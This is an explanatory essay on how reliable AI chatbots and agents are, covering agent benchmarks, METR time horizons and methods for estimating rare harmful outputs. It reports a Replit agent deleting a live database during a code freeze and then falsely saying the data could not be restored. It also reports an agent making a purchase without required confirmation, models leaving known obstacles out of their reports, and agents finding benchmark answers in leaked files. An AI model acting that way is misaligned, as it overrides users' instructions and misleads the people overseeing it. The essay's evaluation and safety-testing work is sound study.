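None of these results comes close to a target counted in nines. A severe error in 2.9% of cases is about one and a half nines, though the questions were unusually difficult and no doctor had checked the answers. NOHARM is also too small to demonstrate much higher reliability. It presents each of its 100 cases in 11 slightly different forms, but results across the forms of a case are strongly correlated (between 0.5 and 0.85), so the 1,100 questions provide only as much information as about 115 to 185 independent ones. By the rule of three, even a result with no severe errors would show only that a system's severe error rate was below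 about 2%.

### The error rates that radiology staff accept

Hospital staff may set a stricter standard for AI than for colleagues. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, describe a radiology department in Copenhagen that had begun using software to assess arthritis in knee X-rays. After the software misclassified its first patient, the researchers asked the department's staff what error rate would be acceptable. The average answer was 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

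This was one department and a low-risk task, so we can infer little from the figures about cancer or emergencies. The researchers suggest that staff distrust AI in general and forgive a colleague more easily. It is also sensible to ask more of the software, because staff know roughly what mistakes a colleague makes, and a lower error limit for AI allows for the possibility that its mistakes are worse. When AI errs in 6.8% of cases and people in 11.3%, the AI does less harm overall if its average error is less than about 1.7 times as harmful as a person's. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, the AI made half as many errors but ten times as many severe ones, and its average error was about ten times as harmful, far more than this margin allows for.

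## Software agents that succeed nine times in ten

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas a medical chatbot gives advice and leaves the next step to the person who asked. An agent is a language model running in a loop with software tools, so it can search the web, run a program or change a database, look at the result and choose what to do next. Definitions vary, as Willison (2025) points out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thinks of an agent as something like an employee or intern.

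An employee's job takes many steps, so even a high success rate on each step can give a low success rate for the whole job. If a task requires all $n$ of its steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the task succeeds with probability $p^n$.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
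| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

In practice the steps are not independent. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can succeed much more often than the table shows, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes much of agents' recent progress to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors, it completes 90.5% of 100-step tasks instead of 36.6%. An agent can also succeed less often than the table shows if an early misunderstanding makes later errors more likely.

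### The march of nines

Karpathy described the work of improving such systems as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and he said each further nine takes about the same amount of work. This is a rule of thumb from his engineering experience, not a measured law. He recalled a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014, more than a decade before the interview. He guessed that the team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

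Karpathy said that products take especially long to perfect when failure can do great harm, as in driving. He thinks serious software has the same problem, since one mistake could leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel raised the common objection that language models already have the general understanding that driving researchers had to build from nothing, so progress should be faster than it was in driving. Karpathy agreed only in part, because he thinks the models still have many gaps.

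Until the nines arrive, a person has to check the work. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a formula for how often. If the person wants each stretch of work between checks to be free of errors with probability at least $R$, the longest stretch is

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\log R}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 99% success per step and a target of 80%, the person must check every 22 steps, or five times in a 100-step task. With a target of 99%, they must check every step. The formula also assumes that the person finds and repairs every error at each check.

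Liang concludes that the amount of checking grows in proportion to the length of the task, which is true as long as the agent doesn't improve. But each additional nine of reliability per step makes the interval between checks about ten times longer. At five nines per step, a person with a 99% target could check every 1,005 steps. If Karpathy is right that every nine takes the same amount of work, then each time that work is done, it removes about 90% of the remaining checks.

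### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Suppose an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while a predictable agent always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have an average success rate of 90%.

A measure called pass^k separates them. It is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts. (The similar-looking pass@k counts a task if at least one attempt succeeds, so it measures what an agent can do, not what it will do.) If $p_t$ is the chance of success on task $t$ and there are $T$ tasks, the expected value is

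$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

For eight attempts, the erratic agent scores $0.9^8$, or 43%, and the predictable agent still scores 90%.

The predictable agent is easier to deploy. A company can try it on each kind of task, find out which ones it fails and give those to people. If an airline's agent can rebook flights but always gets group refunds wrong, the airline can have staff handle group refunds. The erratic agent could fail on any booking, including one it handled correctly yesterday, so someone would have to check all its work.

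This advantage depends on recognising the difficult tasks in advance. If the predictable agent fails whenever a customer has two bookings under slightly different names, nobody may notice the pattern for months. Predictable failures can also be the worst ones, as with a chatbot that gives poor advice mainly in emergencies. The erratic agent also has an advantage: when it fails, a second attempt will usually succeed.

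Real agents lie between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, it would pass eight attempts in a row on about 33% of all the tasks. An agent with the same 50% average that failed at random would do so on only 0.4%. However, METR typically runs each task six times, so even a task that GPT-5 always passed could have a failure rate as high as 39%.

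Companies have begun to report results in this form. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI said in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis on all five attempts. Its average accuracy could be from about 62.5%, if it missed the same questions every time, to about 91%, if it was equally likely to fail on any question.

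### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, measured consistency and several other qualities in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

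Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the names of tool settings. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another AI model then checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity.

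From these runs the researchers calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness: whether the agent copes with faults, changed formats and rewording.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

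An agent that succeeds on a share $p$ of its attempts at a task has an outcome consistency of $(2p-1)^2$ on that task. The erratic agent scores 0.64 and the predictable one scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the researchers wanted to measure reliability separately from ability.

They found that accuracy had risen steeply over two years while overall reliability had improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, shows the 15 agents ranging from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability.

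These two ranges are hard to compare because even the least accurate agent scores 0.69 for reliability. The best accuracy score is 76% of the way from the worst score to a perfect one, and the best reliability score is 58% of the way. Reliability is still improving more slowly than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than it looks from the raw numbers.

The overall figure also combines very different trends. The least reliable agent scores 0.43 for predictability and the most reliable 0.84, and this gap accounts for over three quarters of the difference in their overall scores. Much of the improvement is in calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. A well-calibrated agent that says it is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. But some of the rise in predictability comes from higher accuracy. The researchers summarise predictability with the Brier score, on which an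 agent that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence gets 0.75. One that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% gets 0.91, though its stated confidence is no more useful for identifying its mistakes.

Recognizing their own mistakes is a separate skill, and agents have made less progress on it. The tracker reports the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and the most accurate agent scores only 0.54. Its average confidence may be about right, but its confidence in individual answers would barely help a company decide which ones to check.

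Most agents worked almost normally despite technical faults such as failed tools. Rewording a request caused more trouble, which is surprising because a broken tool seems like a bigger obstacle. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest this is because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and may use a different one each time.

Outcome consistency is low by engineering standards, but the failures are far from random. The tracker's second-ranked agent has an accuracy of 79.0% and an outcome consistency of 0.87. The formula implies that it would succeed twice in a row on roughly three quarters of tasks, compared with 62% if its failures were random. It is therefore closer to the predictable agent than to the erratic one.

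The newest models also broke rules far less often. The least accurate agent on the tracker broke a rule in 33% of tasks, and the most accurate in 1%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall score and treat it as a hard limit, so good scores elsewhere can't offset any decline in safety.

The study is too small to show how rare the worst violations are. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 runs. By the rule of three, an agent with no severe violations in those runs could still commit one in about 2% of runs. If the five attempts at a task usually have the same outcome, the evidence is closer to 26 independent trials, and the rate could be about 11%.

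The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used two benchmarks, with only one set of supporting software for each, and the AI model that judged safety can make mistakes. They set the models to be as predictable as possible where they could, so agents may be less reliable at other settings.

Before the final version, the team fixed two problems in its methods. The original consistency formula gave zero to any task on which the five attempts didn't all agree. The new formula is better but scores agents slightly too high. With five attempts, an agent that succeeded by coin toss would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. The team also discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file they had access to or on websites that had copied the benchmark, and blocked those routes.

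The final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. All were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable. The tracker doesn't yet include GPT-6 Astra or its successors, so it can't show whether the pattern has continued.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research organisation, compares agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. It fits a curve that relates this time to an agent's chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 80%.

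If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the chance of success would fall exponentially with length, and the ratio of the two horizons would be

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The measured ratios are lower. The figures for OpenAI's models below come from METR's evaluations, as relayed by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The third row has METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from December 2025. (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds the longer one to 4 hours and 50 minutes.)

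| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 is about three times that of o3, but its 80% horizon is only a third longer. A company that gave Opus 4.5 tasks of nearly five hours because of the headline figure should have expected it to fail half of them. For the model to succeed four times in five, the company would have had to choose tasks of less than half an hour.

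The ratio may be low because agents fail at certain kinds of task whatever their length. Suppose an agent can never do 16% of the tasks and has a constant risk of failure per minute on the rest. Its 80% horizon would be 0.09 of its 50% horizon, the same ratio as for Opus 4.5. The results for GPT-5 also support this explanation, since it always failed on a third of tasks of similar length.

In OpenAI's records of real work, success fell less with task length than a constant risk of failure per minute would predict. The company reported in November 2026 that its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). With a constant risk, doubling the length would have cut 46% to about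 21%. The type of task mattered more than length. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring the training of models but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs them. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they ask agents to do as the models improved.

These figures are much lower than the benchmark suggests. METR updated its estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts of this trend badly overstate what agents can do in practice, because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark.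 OpenAI's data support his view of what agents can do now, but the success rate of its agents on two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled from 23% in March in a little over half a year.

The estimates are also uncertain. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in the human task times could shift any one horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly change the doubling time. Horizons also changed when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, so figures from the old and new sets aren't comparable.

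### What five nines would look like on METR's scale

Extending the curve from 80% to 99.999% shows roughly how far away five nines is. Opus 4.5's odds of success are 4 to 1 on 27-minute tasks and 1 to 1 on 289-minute tasks. On METR's type of curve, the odds fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles, and here that factor is 1.5. The table compares this curve with one that has the same 50% horizon but assumes a constant risk of failure per minute.

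| Success rate | Horizon with constant risk | Horizon on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4.2 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 99.999% | 0.25 seconds | 0.00005 seconds |

The last row is extrapolated and depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. No human task takes 50 millionths of a second, and the two methods differ there by a factor of about 5,000. METR doesn't publish even a 99% horizon. It says that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. For example, if 1% of tasks have a wrong answer key, a perfect agent would score 99%. Demonstrating five nines takes 300,000 runs without a failure, and an evaluation has about 1,000 runs.

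The curve may have the wrong shape even at 80%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AIs than two-minute tasks. Difficulty rises steadily only outside that range. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 falls at the edge of the flat part, where a small change in the success rate could change the horizon greatly.

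The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same pace, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If the five-nines horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach one hour in about four years starting from the constant-risk figure, or about eight starting from the fitted curve. Neither date is reliable enough to plan around, but a very short horizon today doesn't rule out reaching five nines eventually.

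However, a longer horizon wouldn't show that an agent is safe. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR describes very few of its tasks as "punishing". An agent working on these tasks can usually make a mistake, notice it and try again, and the score doesn't distinguish a harmless failure from one that would have destroyed a customer's records.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software industry forum SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Nine days in, the agent deleted his live database, which The Greek Courier (2025) says held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to make changes.

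The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. He tried anyway, and it worked, as his posts in LatestLY show. Fortune (2025) reports that he didn't know whether the agent had invented its answer or was unaware of the options. The rollback feature covers database changes, according to a description quoted by The Stack. Replit also had backups, according to its chief executive, Amjad Masad, in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

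Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's later explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible, human-sounding account of a mistake without any access to the cause.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating each customer's live database from the one used for development, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes limit what the agent can do, whereas Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could fail to follow.

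The incident would hardly have affected the agent's average success rate per action. If the agent had taken 5,000 actions in nine days and only this one had been wrong, that rate would have been 99.98%. But a single incident can't show that agents delete databases more often than people do. Programmers have made the same mistake, which is why companies keep backups and restrict who can change live data. In Lemkin's trial, the agent had access that a careful company would probably not give to someone in their second week.

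### Whether retries, checks and reversible actions can supply the missing nines

Many engineers would say that an agent doesn't need five nines if the system around it catches its mistakes. In a guest article for VentureBeat, Nikhil Mungel, who builds such systems, recommends fixed workflows, automatic checks on every output, limited retries, reversible actions by default, and human approval for anything permanent. Telephone engineers similarly built dependable exchanges from parts that failed.

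If an agent fails at random on 10% of attempts and a perfect check detects every failure, a second attempt raises the success rate from 90% to 99%, a third to 99.9%, and a fifth to 99.999%, or five nines.

The predictable agent gains nothing from retries, because it fails the same tasks every time. For an agent between the two, retries help only with tasks it can sometimes do. If it can never do 1% of the tasks, retries can't raise its success rate above 99%, though the check can at least pass those tasks to a person.

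To reach five nines, the check must also catch 99.99% of the agent's mistakes. If it lets through one in every 100 wrong results, and the agent retries until the check accepts something, about 0.11% of the accepted results will be wrong. That puts reliability a little under three nines, however many attempts the agent makes.

A program can test whether a total matches the invoices or whether a customer number exists, and it does so the same way every time. Liang notes that people need much less effort to check output that a computer can test, such as code with a good set of tests. But tests catch only the errors someone thought to test for, and a program that passes them all may still do the wrong job. A second language model can check more kinds of output, but it tends to make some of the same mistakes as the first.

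The agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking its work. The Princeton scores show that an agent's confidence often fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Lemkin recovered his data only because he didn't accept the agent's word.

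Retrying is also safe only if a failed attempt does no harm. An agent that sends a payment, receives no confirmation and tries again may pay twice. More attempts mean more chances of a destructive mistake. If an agent succeeds on only 10% of attempts at a difficult task and may try five times, it will make about four attempts on average, with roughly four times the risk of a single attempt.

Making actions reversible removes much of this risk because failures become less severe. An agent that works on a copy of a database can delete it without lasting damage, and one that drafts an email instead of sending it gives someone time to correct it. This only works if a person can undo the action, somebody notices the mistake in time, and the agent cannot delete the backups. Nobody can recall private data after a leak, and a shop that notices a wrong price after a month may already have lost a lot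 of money.

Mungel proposes human approval for permanent actions. This can work well if such actions are rare. If an agent requests 200 approvals a day and each needs a minute of thought, the person spends over three hours a day on them and may start to approve without reading. The software must also enforce the approval requirement. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's required confirmation.

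An agent can be valuable long before it has many nines if a person reviews its work and mistakes are easy to undo. OpenAI's own agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, yet the median researcher there used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was that a team would rather lose 40% of its people for three months than lose its coding agents. These staff work for a company that sells agents, but they also see the failures every day. Requiring five nines for this work would give up a large benefit to prevent mistakes that mostly waste time.

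A company can therefore accept a modest success rate for finishing tasks and set a much stricter limit on permanent damage, as Bell's engineers did with separate objectives for mishandled calls and downtime. The stricter limit would be hard to prove by testing, but the company can withhold the permissions that make the damage possible. If the access controls work, an agent without write access to the live database can't delete it, even if it badly misunderstands its instructions.

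## Chatbots with a billion users and failures too rare to test

A company can limit the damage from an agent by withholding permissions, but a chatbot can do harm with words alone. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. At that scale, a failure that affects one user in 100,000 each week, which is five nines of reliability per user, affects 12,000 people a week.

Five nines per message would allow many more failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, five nines, or one failure in 100,000 messages, would mean 25,000 failures a day, and one in a million would still mean 2,500.

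These counts are the number of messages multiplied by the failure rate, so they depend on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest includes only harmful answers, a wider one adds other answers where the model should have refused, and the widest adds gibberish.

A large number of failures isn't enough to justify withdrawing a chatbot, because having more users increases the benefits too. If a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users persuaded one in 1,000 of them to see a doctor in time, it would help 1.2 million people a week.

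### Conversations about suicide and psychosis

In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI estimated how many of them showed signs of a mental health crisis. The last column below shows what the numbers would be if the same shares applied to 1.2 billion users.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million | Of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
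| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |

These people may need help, but the chatbot did not necessarily fail them. OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. By its automated grading, an updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. In difficult conversations about psychosis and similar symptoms, the figure rose from 27% to 92%.

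If the remaining 9% applied to all 1.8 million people, 162,000 a week would get a poor response. That is probably far too high, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test. If the real failure rate were 1%, the number would be 18,000. The percentages also count all poor responses equally, though leaving out a helpline number is much less serious than encouraging someone to hurt themselves.

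As with medical emergencies, an average over all messages would hide these failures. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a chatbot could answer all of these badly and still have a success rate of 99.95%.

A five-nines target for these conversations would be hard even to define. When OpenAI asked clinicians to grade responses, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so whether a model met the target would depend on who graded it.

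### Failures that appear only after thousands of tries

A thousand test conversations without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Measuring a very low rate takes even more tests than showing that it is below a limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million runs, which would contain about 100 failures.

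Testers can learn more from each question by asking it repeatedly. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 requests that they should refuse. With the randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With it switched on and 10,000 tries per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

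Each request therefore has its own probability of failure, and a test that asks it once reveals very little about that probability.

### Anthropic's forecasts from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast failures among many queries from a test of a few. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their method has four steps:

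1. For each test query, measure the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The direct way is to sample many answers and count. A cheaper way is to choose one specific bad answer and calculate the model's probability of producing it word for word, which takes a single run.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
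4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$. The score at that point gives the highest probability to expect among $n$ queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. For many distributions, the largest values follow such a line closely once the sample is big enough.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that the 1% most likely to fail each have a failure probability of at least one in a million, and the single worst has one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4, a reduction in size of one third. If the scores follow a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

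| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one that fails about once every 60 tries.

The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure when users send $n$ queries once each:

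$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is very unlikely to fail. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 63%.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries asking for dangerous information on each of 19 subjects. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

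Some of the other forecasts were very far off. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts as the figure of 72% within a factor of ten, the rest were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. But the method was too optimistic only 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too optimistic 72% of the time.

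Most of these tests used the probability of one specific bad answer, but a real chatbot could express the same information in many ways. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time in 75% of cases.

The method clearly improves on counting failures in a small test, but it needs the test queries to resemble the real ones. If an approach fails, users who want a harmful answer will try another. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT messages is a 2.5-million-fold increase. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, add that the straight line may reflect the mix of prompts in the test more than the model's behaviour. If so, a different mix of users could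 need a different line.

### Importance sampling and its alternative

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, worked on the related problem of estimating how often a model produces a particular output when its inputs are drawn at random from a known distribution. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods on outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

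Importance sampling deliberately tests the inputs most likely to cause the output, then corrects for having done so. If an input $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in normal use and $Q(x)$ in the test, each failure counts with weight $P(x)/Q(x)$. With $N$ tests, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failures}}\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a model fails on 10% of messages that contain a certain rare word and never on others, and the word appears in one message in a million. The true failure rate is one in 10 million. A tester puts the word in half of 1,000 test messages and sees 50 failures. The tester weights each failure by $0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002$, so the estimated failure rate is $50 \times 0.000002/1000$, which is one in 10 million. Random testing would take about 10 million messages to produce one failure.

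The tester has to find the word first, though. Wu and Hilton's versions of importance sampling searched for it automatically by calculating which changes to an input would make the rare output more likely.

An alternative, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding a single failure. For many ordinary inputs, it records the numbers inside the model just before the model produces an output. It then splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, producing about 4.3 billion artificial records from 65,536 real ones. The estimate is the share of artificial records that would produce the rare output.

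Wu and Hilton gave each method 65,536 runs of the model and checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion random inputs. Both methods beat random testing, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. But the models were tiny, with at most four layers, and each output was a single token (a word or part of one). A harmful answer from a chatbot is much longer, and many wordings would be equally harmful.

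The researchers are still interested in the weaker method because finding a failing input can be practically impossible. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work backwards from output to input. A search for a failing input would find nothing, but someone who understood how the function scrambles its input could still estimate how often each output occurs.

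### Cheaper estimates in 2026

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often found no failures for the rarest outputs, so it returned an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate because it treats the two parts of each record as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

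Their own method works in stages, much as nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance multiply to a probability of one in a billion. It was more accurate than the older method on two of three small models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it erred on the high side, so someone looking for possible catastrophes might reasonably prefer it.

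Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete chatbot answers. They sampled from a version of each model that they had altered to be less safe, then reweighted the results to correct for the change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also had another model reword each request in 25 ways. In one case, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, though the meaning hardly changed. A very low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that a similar wording is safe.

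Pernice and Aranguri blended a model with a less safe version of itself. They measured the failure rate in blends where failures were common, then extended the trend to estimate the original model's rate. The method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing to distinguish prompts on which the model sometimes failed from those on which it never failed in 100,000 tries. However, distinguishing these prompts is easier than estimating each failure rate accurately, and they tested only one small model.

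Liu and colleagues don't need a second model. They pause the original model partway through many answers and group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end badly. They then copy answers from the rare, risky groups and drop some from the common, safe ones, adjusting each answer's weight to keep the total correct. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Savings like these could make it feasible to test whether a system meets five nines for a specific failure. If a method needed 30 times fewer runs, a test that would otherwise require 300,000 clean trials would require 10,000. But someone has to specify the failure in advance, and a program has to recognise it. If a model fails once in 100,000 answers and the program wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

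### Redwood Research's attempt at high reliability

Estimating a failure rate doesn't reduce it. In a project published in 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California, tried to make failures extremely rare. A language model had to continue short pieces of fiction without ever describing someone getting hurt. Such a description served as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe.

Redwood trained a second model, a classifier, to score each proposed continuation and reject any that seemed risky. Contractors then looked for injuries the classifier missed, and Redwood used those examples to train it further, which is called adversarial training.

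With a strict threshold, the classifier cut the share of continuations with an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the lowest rate Redwood could measure. That is 99.997% reliability, or four and a half nines. Adversarial training doubled the time that contractors using a software tool needed to find a new mistake, from 13 to 26 minutes. But it didn't lower the failure rate on ordinary stories, which the strict threshold had already reduced.

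The researchers later wrote that they had fallen well short of their aim, a system that never failed as far as they could tell. It still failed on some random stories, and some of the remaining mistakes were blatant. They also said their first announcement had been too positive. They didn't conclude that adversarial training can't work, because better training choices might have produced a better result.

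### How reliable human drivers are

Redwood's four and a half nines look poor beside the figures in Alyssa Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022). Vance argued that machine-learning benchmarks measure average performance, while driving and many other jobs require matching people's worst-case performance. She took the American death rate of about one per 100 million miles and assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile. That gives one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions. (This is ten nines. The percentage in her post has eleven.)

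The result depends heavily on the assumption of 100 decisions per mile. At 30 mph, that is one decision every 1.2 seconds, which is reasonable for small adjustments to speed and steering. But as a reader called ArthurB replied, few of those decisions could kill someone, and a driver can easily correct most mistakes with the next decision. If only one decision per mile could kill someone, drivers would have eight nines of reliability instead of ten.

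In this comparison, Vance also counted every wrong output for AI but only deaths for drivers. Suppose a driver makes a mistake in one decision out of 10,000, which is four nines and slightly worse than Redwood's classifier. If only one mistake in a million were fatal, the death rate would still be one in 10 billion decisions. Drivers notice most mistakes in time, other drivers make room, and engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars to make mistakes less deadly.

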